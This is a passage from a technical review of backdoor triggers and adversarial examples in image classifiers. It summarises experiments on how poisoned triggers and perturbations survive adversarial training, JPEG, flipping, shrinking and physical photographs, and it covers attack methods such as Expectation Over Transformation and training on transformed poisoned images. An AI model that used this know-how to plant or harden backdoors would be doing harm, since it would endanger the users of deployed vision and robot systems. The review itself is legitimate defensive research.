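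The main experimental evidence comes from adversarial training, which replaces training images with adversarial versions and teaches the model to label them correctly. This should reduce the model's reliance on fragile features. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained models on poisoned data with and without adversarial training. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels correct. This "clean-label" attack is harder to notice than one that relabels images, but the trigger is also harder for the model to learn.

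| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more effective on all three datasets. To explain this, Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction. The adversarially trained model relied more on features that people would recognise, and the researchers concluded that it also learned the trigger more easily because the trigger is a robust feature.

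One conference reviewer accepted the effect but objected that the explanation had no solid basis in theory or experiment, since it rested on an image example. The reviewer asked whether reducing the model's sensitivity to its input pixels would have the same effect. In reply, the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on that sensitivity. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 0% to 13.2% and backdoor success rose from 45.3% to 99.3%. The reviewer still found the explanation too weak. The experiment makes the trade-off more credible, but it doesn't identify robust features as the cause.

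Some of the paper's results fit the explanation poorly. Weng and colleagues class a trigger that removes the blue from a small region as non-robust, yet adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Adding "denoising layers" to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model raised the sticker's ASR to 99.6%, although the model's accuracy on adversarial examples stayed at 0%. Weng and colleagues also told reviewers that backdoors with changed labels succeeded about equally often under ordinary and adversarial training, so the trade-off may mainly affect triggers that are hard to learn.

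### Different kinds of adversarial training

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary training succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives mixed results for "natural backdoors", patterns that work as triggers although no one planted them. On ImageNet models, the success rate of one such backdoor fell to 20% at an adversarial training strength of 1.0, but a search at strength 3.0 still found one that worked 60% of the time.

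Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trace much of the disagreement to the type and strength of adversarial training. Weng and colleagues used a type that limits how much each pixel's value may change. Spatial adversarial training moves pixels instead of changing their values.

Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, training with pixel-value changes raised the ASR as the limit on those changes grew, up to 100% at 12/255 of the full range. At 16/255 the ASR fell close to zero, but clean accuracy was down to about 70%. Spatial training reduced the ASR to 3.0% with clean accuracy of 84.2%. The results were reversed for the Blended trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty covering the whole image. Pixel-value training at only 4/255 cut its ASR from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at around 80%.

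The turning point at 16/255 may not hold in general. Weng and colleagues reported, in their reply to reviewers, a backdoor success rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. Gao and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the training images, a tenth of the share in Weng's main experiments, which may account for the difference.

Gao and colleagues also found that training with random changes lowers the ASR much less than training with worst-case changes, which parallels the √d result. For the BadNets trigger, the ASR was 45.0% with random spatial distortions and 3.0% with spatial adversarial training, at about the same loss of clean accuracy. For the Blended trigger, it was 56.9% with random noise and 4.6% with worst-case changes, at similar clean accuracy.

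Training on both kinds of adversarial change at once reduced the average ASR across seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. These percentages do not apply to preprocessing, because these defences change what a model learns from poisoned data, whereas preprocessing is applied to the inputs of a model that has already learned the trigger. Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial training works against patches because moving the pixels easily distorts them. If they are right, how well a trigger survives depends on whether the change disrupts the particular pattern the model has learned, as with the shifted white square.

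## Experiments on adversarial examples under input transformations

The belief that preprocessing works against adversarial examples rests largely on experiments from 2016 and 2017. In almost all of them, researchers computed the perturbation for a classifier without preprocessing, then transformed the perturbed images and counted how many the classifier again labeled correctly.

### Photographs of printed images

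Kurakin and colleagues tested whether printed adversarial examples would still fool a classifier after being photographed. They photographed sheets of clean and adversarial images by hand under ordinary indoor lighting, and used QR codes in the corners to crop and straighten each picture. They made no effort to help the perturbations survive.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working once the image was photographed. Each test used 102 images, either chosen at random or filtered so that every attack had already succeeded with at least 80% confidence. The basic iterative method pushes the image away from its true label in small steps, while the least-likely method pushes it towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the destruction rates for photographs.

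| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| | Filtered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| | Filtered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely iterative | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| | Filtered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

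The least-likely method reduced accuracy more than the other attacks when the classifier received the digital images directly, but less than the others when it received photographs of printed copies. On random images at ε = 16, it cut accuracy to 1.0% before printing, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of clean images. With the one-step method, accuracy was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% on the photographs, so photographing the images did not help the defender.

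If the geometric argument is right, a confident mistake should be harder to undo. The one-step results fit this, since the filtered examples survived more often than the random ones. With the basic iterative method, the filtered examples survived less often at every ε, so a high score before a transformation doesn't reliably predict what the model will do afterwards. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that a camera can't reproduce. The filtered images in this test may also have been easier to recognise, since at ε = 16 the classifier got 93.3% of their clean photographs right, against 72.9% for the random images.

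Kurakin and colleagues also applied simulated distortions separately to 1,000 images, with ε at 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked a stop-sign detector, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For an iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5. The detector also had trouble with clean signs, finding 65% of them at the shorter distance and only 28% at the longer one. When they attacked a traffic-sign classifier with the one-step method, the destruction rate fell with distance, from 70% to 22%, probably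 because that perturbation was coarser and easier to see from further away. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Transformations as a deliberate defence

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations as defences for ImageNet classifiers. For cropping and rescaling, they took 30 random 90 by 90 pixel crops from a 224 by 224 image, enlarged each crop to full size and averaged the predictions. This changes the position and scale of the perturbation. Each crop covers only about 16% of the image, so a small trigger in one corner would fall outside nearly all of them. They set bit-depth reduction to eight levels and JPEG compression to quality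 75 out of 100.

Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the picture from a random half of its pixel values. Let x be the input and M a mask that is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the rest. The defender looks for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term holds z to the surviving values, and the second favours smooth images, in which a faint perturbation tends to disappear.

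Image quilting replaces all of the input's pixels with patches from clean photographs. The defender keeps a database of a million such patches, each 5 by 5 pixels. For every part of the input, the algorithm finds similar patches in the database, picks one and cuts the overlaps so that the seams don't show. The attacker still has some influence over which patches the algorithm selects.

Guo and colleagues used four attacks: the one-step and iterative methods, Carlini–Wagner, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary. An ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier labelled 76% of clean images correctly. Without a defence, the one-step method succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks nearly every time. Averaging over crops restored accuracy on attacked images to 40–60%, and total-variation minimisation and quilting restored it to 30–40%.

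Part of the remaining loss came from the transformations themselves, which produced images unlike those the network had trained on, so Guo and colleagues retrained it on transformed images. They then compared an attacker who had only the ordinary network with one who had the retrained network. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy when the perturbation's length averages 6% of the image's.

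| Attack | Quilting, attacker has the ordinary network | Quilting, attacker has the retrained network | Cropping, attacker has the retrained network | Total variation, attacker has the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| One-step | 65.5% | 39.6% | 49.5% | 31.4% |
| Iterative | 65.6% | 33.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
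| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

With quilting as the defence, accuracy was 26 to 34 percentage points lower when the attacker had access to the network under attack. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were already weak defences at this stage. Even the better-informed attacker knew nothing about the transformation, so all these attacks were static, meaning they were not adapted to the preprocessing.

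Guo and colleagues thought that even an attacker who knew about the defence would struggle against quilting and total-variation minimisation, because both lack a simple gradient and involve random choices. They expected median filtering to be a weak defence because an attacker can calculate gradients through it.

### Perturbations that anticipate the transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that Lu and colleagues' question has a positive answer. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability P(y | x′) that the model gives a wrong label y to one finished image x′. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, raises the average over many transformed versions of x′. With t drawn at random from a chosen range of transformations, the attacker maximises

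E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[‖t(x′) − t(x)‖],

where E denotes the average over t. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original x, as the classifier would receive them both.

The earlier linear example helps explain why this works. If the clean score is −1 and the attacker expects filters to remove up to half of a perturbation, the attacker will look for one that adds more than 2 to the score. If the defender may shift the image, the attacker will look for a pattern that the model responds to in several positions. Such patterns are hard to rule out because a useful transformation has to leave clean images recognisable, and the attacker can try to imitate whatever features the model relies on after the transformation.

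Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made one adversarial example from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and applied 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise to each example. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the true label 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same changes. The team also made adversarial surface patterns for three-dimensional objects, and the classifier gave the attacker's label to 83.4% of simulated views. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle with such a pattern, it classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 and as a turtle in two. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

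An adversarial perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more kinds of transformation. For instance, surviving rotation alone takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. This matters for the comparison with backdoors because a typical trigger is already much larger than a minimal adversarial perturbation.

An attacker may not need to know which transformation to expect. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged over Gaussian noise only, but the resulting examples survived blur, JPEG compression and rotation, as well as noise, better than ordinary ones. The researchers computed the examples on one network and tested them on another, so the advantage did not depend on access to the target model.

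### The 2018 re-evaluation

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the argument that random, non-differentiable transformations are hard to attack. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on making gradients missing, random or otherwise unusable. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

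One of the six was the set of transformations from Guo and colleagues. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction round values off, which destroys the gradient, but they return an image g(x) that looks much like the input x. The attacker can therefore run the real transformation to see what the model does, and pretend that g changes nothing when working out which way to adjust the pixels:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

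The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For random cropping, the attacker averages the gradient over random crops, as in Expectation Over Transformation. To attack quilting and total-variation minimisation, the attacker needs both the gradient estimate and the averaging.

Guo and colleagues' strongest defences kept accuracy above 60% against static attacks with a perturbation of 1% of the image's length. With perturbations of the same size, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 0% and obtained the label they chose every time. They added that quilting might work better against an attacker who lacked full details of the process.

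They also attacked a defence by Xie and colleagues that enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it at random to a fixed size. Xie and colleagues had tested it against attacks on a small set of fixed resizing patterns, reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest, and dismissed an attack on all possible patterns as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over all the patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. This held even when an attack counted as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer all ten times it was tested.

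These results explain why the transformations had looked so effective in static tests. The transformations removed particular perturbations and made new ones harder to find, but an attacker with a better search method could still find many adversarial examples.

### Universal perturbations and patches

One universal perturbation works on many images, which is also the main practical advantage of a trigger. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a faint universal perturbation, v. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and skips those whose label v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest addition to v that changes the label, adds it, and trims v back to a size limit.

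Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, and limited to 10 units per pixel value, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen ImageNet images, depending on the network. A perturbation computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed at least 53.6% of labels on each of five others. The misclassified images tended to receive one of a few dominant labels. This somewhat resembles a backdoor, which sends images to one label, but the attacker had not chosen these labels.

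*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested whether six fixed input transformations could protect GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, from several universal perturbations. The transformations were averaging over ten crops, Gaussian blur, median filtering, bilateral filtering (which smooths an image but keeps its edges), JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. All six reduced the share of changed labels, some considerably, but most still left it above 45%. They also lowered clean accuracy. On a wider set of networks, whenever bilateral filtering or JPEG compression blocked the attack well, clean accuracy fell sharply.

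So these perturbations were fairly resistant to transformations, even though earlier methods of making them did not account for transformations, as Xu and Singh (2022) point out in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Their own method optimises over a set of basic transformations. They report that the resulting perturbations also survive some transformations outside that set, including simulated fog and JPEG compression.

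An adversarial patch looks even more like a local trigger. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the perturbation and designed a conspicuous sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object. They optimised the patch p to maximise

E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A places the patch on image x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t. The average runs over images and locations as well as transformations, so the same patch has to work in any scene. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label was "toaster" with 99% confidence. No one had tampered with the network.

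*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls universal patches a "ghost" backdoor because the weakness is already present in the clean model. It adds that a backdoor attacker can choose any pattern, whereas the universal patches that work depend on the model, and that a planted trigger usually succeeds more often, especially when the attacker wants a specific label. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a much larger patch than an attack on a single image would. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a very small trigger-like patch in an ordinary ImageNet network, which suggests that a patch does not always have to be large.

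An adversarial patch may survive shifting and resizing better than a backdoor trigger that the attacker always puts in the same corner, which is the reverse of the usual claim. The reason is that the patch is trained at random positions, sizes and angles. This prediction covers only spatial changes, because Brown and colleagues did not run their patches through filters or compression. It does suggest that an attacker can make a pattern resist a transformation through its design, without changing the model.

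### Fixed preprocessing in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations show the same gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) applied JPEG compression to the inputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and varied what the attacker knew. With compression and no attack, accuracy was 70.30%. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 or 8/255 of its range.

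| What the attacker does about JPEG | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and attacks the bare classifier | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Runs it but treats its gradient as that of an unchanged image | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Calculates gradients through a smooth version of it | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Calculates gradients through a network trained to imitate it | 5.19% | 0.24% |

JPEG compression still looks like a good defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but the smallest adjustment to the attack removes most of the benefit. An attack of ten steps is also fairly weak. With 400 steps through the smooth version of JPEG, accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 fell to 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images. Some learned compression models and purification with diffusion models held up better in the same tests, but they are a different kind of preprocessing.

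The static result also holds for newer systems. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that read a screenshot and choose where to click to follow an instruction. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a mild blur each cut the targeted attack's success rate to below 5% on both models tested, OS-Atlas and UGround. JPEG reduced clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25% on OS-Atlas and by less than one percentage point on UGround. The attacker did not know about the preprocessing, and the paper explicitly makes no claim that these defences would stop an adaptive attack.

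Static tests are still common. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) evaluates blur, JPEG compression, median filtering, bit-depth reduction, resizing, and a combination of blur and JPEG against only the one-step method, a non-adaptive attack. One-step perturbations survived transformations best in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, so such a test can make preprocessing look less effective than it would against static iterative attacks. It also does not cover adaptive attacks.

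*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines whether compression can help the attacker. It compares ordinary attacks with attacks that compress the image first and then perturb the compressed version, under the same limits on perturbation size. Such attacks threaten systems that store or transmit compressed images, but they do not directly test JPEG as a defence, because a defender compresses each submitted image after the attacker has perturbed it.

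Fixed preprocessing works against adversarial examples only when the attack is static. Even then, it can restore most labels after a finely tuned iterative attack, but far fewer after a strong one-step attack or a universal perturbation. It may still be worth using where attackers are unlikely to know about it and can't test their images against the complete system. Against an attacker who can do both, accuracy falls close to zero, so preprocessing does no better than it is claimed to do against backdoors. If triggers survive preprocessing better than adversarial examples, this can therefore be true only of static adversarial examples.

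## Experiments that flip, shift or resize triggers

Early evidence against the claim came from experiments that moved the trigger within the image. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) noted that most earlier attacks used the same trigger in the same place during training and testing. They asked whether a slightly different trigger would still work.

### Changing location and appearance separately

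Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location, which is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that contains it, and its appearance, which is the colour and arrangement of its pixels. They used the BadNets attack to plant a backdoor in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. A quarter of the training images carried the trigger, a 3 by 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. With the square in its usual place, the attack success rate was 100%.

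They first moved the square on the test images without changing its appearance. A move of two or three pixels, less than 10% of the image's width, cut the ASR to below 50%. The same thing happens in the linear example when the shifted square lands on zero weights. The networks were much less tolerant of movement in the trigger than in objects such as birds and cars.

Li and colleagues next left the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which had a value of 128 in training. The ASR fell sharply as the pixels got darker, but brightening them, up to 255, made no difference. The geometric argument predicts this asymmetry, since a brighter patch adds more to the score of the attacker's label. They did not vary the trigger's shape, and they draw no general rule about appearance.

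*Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) reports a broader version of the test on a backdoored model that recognises 2,622 people. The trigger was altered before being pasted into the picture, and the face was left unchanged. The unaltered trigger, a square pattern tailored to the model, had an ASR of 89%. Misplacing the square and covering parts of it lowered the ASR most. Shrinking it did much more harm than enlarging it, and adjusting its sharpness had almost no effect. Some changes helped the attacker, such as raising the contrast or shifting the square towards the centre of the picture.

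Pasquini and Böhme found no imperceptible change that brought the ASR below 50%, and they call the attack "somewhat robust". This doesn't contradict the results on CIFAR-10, because a shift of two or three pixels is visible in an image 32 pixels wide. The same proportion of a 224-pixel-wide photograph would be 14 to 21 pixels.

In these tests, nearly every face that did not get the attacker's label got its correct one. In the SIG example, by contrast, ShrinkPad replaced one wrong label with another. The tests also showed that the ASR can overstate how well a trigger survives. In a second model, which estimates age, the ASR never fell below 40%, even when the researchers covered the trigger completely. That model was inaccurate to begin with, and the poisoning had made it give the attacker's label to almost every face it got wrong.

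### Flip and ShrinkPad

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't move it alone, so Li and colleagues proposed moving the whole image. Flip mirrors the image from left to right, which sends a trigger in the bottom right corner to the bottom left. ShrinkPad, set to four pixels, has three steps:

1. Shrink the 32 by 32 image to 28 by 28, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones.
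2. Place the smaller image at a random position in a 32 by 32 frame.
3. Fill the rest of the frame with zeros, which makes a black border.

The smaller image fits into the frame in 5 × 5 = 25 positions, and a trigger in the bottom right corner stays there in only one of them. In the others, it shifts left, upward or both, by at most four pixels in each direction. The averaging also blends the trigger with its surroundings, so ShrinkPad changes the trigger's location and appearance, whereas Flip mainly changes its location.

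Li and colleagues tested both defences against three attacks. For BadNets they replaced the grey pixels with white. Their Blended attack used the same small square at 20% opacity, so its trigger was local, unlike in Blended attacks that cover the whole picture. The label-consistent attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, used a symmetrical pattern at 25% opacity. The table gives the results for ResNet-34.

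| Defence | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Label-consistent: ASR | Label-consistent: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.1% | 100% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Flip | 0.8% | 93.6% | 0.8% | 92.8% | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| ShrinkPad, 1 pixel | 58.1% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 90.4% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | 14.9% | 92.1% | 18.2% | 90.9% | 24.2% | 90.5% |
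| ShrinkPad, 3 pixels | 6.5% | 90.7% | 6.5% | 90.7% | 11.1% | 90.3% |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 1.5% | 91.4% | 1.8% | 90.6% | 4.8% | 89.9% |

The triggers survived slightly more shrinking on VGG-19. Shrinking by one pixel left the ASR above 91% for all three attacks, and shrinking by two pixels left it between 22.7% for BadNets and 67.1% for the label-consistent attack. Shrinking by four pixels lowered it to between 1.6% and 3.7%. ShrinkPad with four pixels cut the ASR by more than 90 percentage points in all six combinations of attack and network. Flip did not lower the ASR of the label-consistent attack on either network, because that attack's trigger is symmetrical and looks the same when mirrored.

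Flip lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and four-pixel ShrinkPad lowered it by between 2.5 and 4.3 points. Their effect on the ASR was mostly similar to that of Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, which repair the model itself and took between about 400 and 80,000 seconds to run. Li and colleagues didn't count how many triggered images got their correct label back, but they plotted which pixels most influenced the model. After ShrinkPad, these pixels traced the object instead of the trigger. That makes it plausible that images regained their correct labels, but later benchmarks are a better test because they cover many more attacks.

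The faint 20% square was not clearly easier to remove than the white one. After two-pixel shrinking, it had the higher ASR on both networks, although Abbasi and colleagues describe less visible triggers as often more fragile under physical changes.

### Noise and colour changes

The same triggers resisted changes that left them in place. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-34 on images with added Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the BadNets model's clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the ASR stayed at 100%. Across all three attacks and four noise levels, the ASR was never below 98.7%.

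Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation had little more effect. The lowest attack success rate among the 48 results was 92.6%, for the label-consistent attack under the strongest brightness change.

The noise experiment provides some of the numbers missing from Jin and colleagues' Remark 8. Cao and Gong's vote on CIFAR-10 used noise with a standard deviation of about 3 units, which is weaker than any noise in this experiment. For these three local triggers, Jin and colleagues were therefore almost certainly right about voting.

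However, triggers and adversarial perturbations differ little in how well they survive colour changes, since most adversarial perturbations also survived changes in brightness and contrast in Kurakin and colleagues' simulations.

Distance from the decision boundary cannot explain all of these results. The white square still worked under noise that made the model misclassify most clean images, which suggests that images with the trigger lie far from the boundary, but shrinking the image by two pixels cut the trigger's ASR to 14.9%.

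### Triggers trained on transformed images

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defence and applies random flips and random ShrinkPad to the poisoned training images. The BadNets ASR was then 100% on both networks, whether the defender used Flip or ShrinkPad with two or four pixels. The Blended attack's ASR stayed at 98.7% or above. The label-consistent attack's ASR ranged from 86.3% to 98.7%, although on VGG-19 it fell from 95.6% to 86.0% without any defence. Li and colleagues think this attack had too few poisoned images to teach the model such a variable trigger.

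The model might instead have learned the black border that ShrinkPad leaves as a second trigger. To rule this out, the researchers transformed the clean training images in the same way, so that a black border no longer predicted the attacker's label.

The added robustness held only for about as much shrinking as the attacks were trained with, which was up to four pixels. The ASR fell steeply when the defender shrank the image further. A defender can exploit this, but stronger shrinking also removes more detail from clean images, and Li and colleagues do not report how it affected clean accuracy.

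A backdoor attacker prepares for shifts and resizing by changing what the model learns. Expectation Over Transformation uses the same idea, but the adversarial attacker changes the perturbation instead.

### Photographs of physical triggers

A camera changes a trigger's position, size, angle and lighting all at once, so photographs are a harsher test than any single transformation. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets square and photographed them from near and far. In all the pictures they show, the ordinary backdoor failed and the one trained on transformed images succeeded. They present this as evidence that a set of simple transformations can approximate the changes a camera makes, but the test covers only a handful of pictures and they give no success rate.

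Adversarial perturbations did better in one comparable test. Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed one-step adversarial examples, which often still worked. But they had used QR codes to straighten the photographs, which put the perturbations back roughly where they had been. The difference between the two results may therefore come from alignment rather than the kind of attack.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) tested how transforming the training images affects backdoor attacks on a face-recognition model. The triggers were a black square 6 centimetres wide, a black triangle and black-framed glasses. Simple scenes had no difficult photographic conditions, while complex scenes combined several, such as unusual angles, distances and lighting. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

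| Trigger | Simple scenes, ordinary training | Simple scenes, transformed training images | Complex scenes, ordinary training | Complex scenes, transformed training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

Each figure is an average over five target people, with 20 photographs each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap in complex scenes is far too large to be chance. Xue and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images for one target. With 50, the ordinary square worked every time in simple scenes but only 15% of the time in complex ones, so a model can learn a trigger perfectly and still fail to recognise it from another angle. The square trained on transformed images worked 90% of the time in complex scenes.

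A larger study seems at first to contradict this. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without one of seven objects as a trigger, producing 3,205 images. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven triggers (sunglasses, a bandana, dot stickers, white tape and two temporary tattoos) reached an ASR of 98% to 100% on VGG16 and 81% to 100% on two other networks.

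There are two likely reasons for the high numbers. Xue and colleagues point out that the volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance, which matches their own simple scenes. Wenger and colleagues also enlarged their small dataset by randomly flipping the training images, rotating them by up to 30° and shifting them by up to 10% of their width or height. They applied these standard transformations to the poisoned images as well as the clean ones, so the attack got much of the benefit of transformed training images without any special effort.

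This also limits how far a defender can rely on Li and colleagues' result for Flip. An ASR of about 1% after mirroring implies that the trigger rarely, if ever, appeared on the left during training. If an owner trains on a poisoned dataset and randomly mirrors the images, as is common, the model will probably learn the trigger on both sides, and Flip will fail even though the attacker never planned for it.

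The seventh trigger, a pair of earrings, reached only 69% on VGG16. Wenger and colleagues traced this to position, since face-recognition models rely mostly on the centre of the face. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose to 99%. When they moved the other accessories to the neck, it fell to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana. They trained new models for each position, so these results show where a trigger is easy to learn, but not whether it still works if someone moves it after training.

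Wenger and colleagues also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs, without preparing the models for these changes. The attack success rate for the sunglasses and the bandana stayed high even where accuracy on clean faces dropped noticeably. For some of the smaller objects, the attack success rate fell along with accuracy.

### Robust by nature and robust by training

Ordinary backdoor training was enough to make the small triggers in these experiments resist noise and colour changes. Resistance to changes of position, size and angle mostly required variety in the training images, although the symmetrical trigger's shape alone protected it from Flip.

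Recent work on object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, fits this division. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a 50-pixel-wide trigger in the top left corner of 640-pixel images. The ASR averaged 83% when the trigger was within about 30 pixels of that corner, but 5.9% across the whole image. This trigger tolerated far larger shifts than the 3-pixel square did, but not obviously larger ones relative to its width. Training with the trigger in two places raised the whole-image average to between 17.4% and 47.4%, though most of the successes were still near the trained positions.

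Liu and colleagues also resized the trigger. When it replaced the pixels underneath, its ASR was 87% at the trained size, about 70% at double that size and below 10% when shrunk to 10 pixels. As in Pasquini and Böhme's tests, shrinking did more harm than enlarging. *BadCLIP++* (2026) similarly reports that, with photographed stickers, BadNets became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or off-centre, while a trigger designed for such conditions continued to work.

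Triggers that are whole objects appear to be more robust. *FlowHijack* (2026) attacks a model that controls a robot, using an upside-down cup as the trigger. On a standard set of robot tasks, the ASR stayed above 95% when the cup was between half and twice its normal size, and the attack also withstood changes in the cup's position. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker plants the backdoor by flipping bits in the stored model instead of poisoning its training data. The ASR was still 81.03% with the trigger object at half size. Wherever the object was placed in the tests, the robot completed at most 9.72% of its tasks.

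*CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects as the trigger. In four real-world videos with varied lighting, angles and distances, the attack succeeded nearly every time against two object detectors. More extreme angles and distances lowered its success rate by only about 5%.

A plausible reason is that these models can already recognise a cup in many positions and sizes, so a backdoor tied to the cup works across them too, whereas a model has to learn to recognise a square of arbitrary pixels from scratch. If so, a defender can't easily disable the trigger by moving or resizing the image, because any change that stops the model from recognising the cup is likely to stop it from recognising the other objects it needs to detect.

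## Experiments that compress or filter triggers

Compression and smoothing remove fine detail from a trigger but leave it in place, so they should degrade a trigger made of fine detail more than a solid patch. Flipping or shifting an image, by contrast, moves the trigger but mostly preserves its pattern.

### How JPEG discards fine detail

JPEG describes an image as a sum of patterns, some broad and some fine, and stores the fine ones less precisely. For the brightness of an image, it works in three steps:

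1. Split the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
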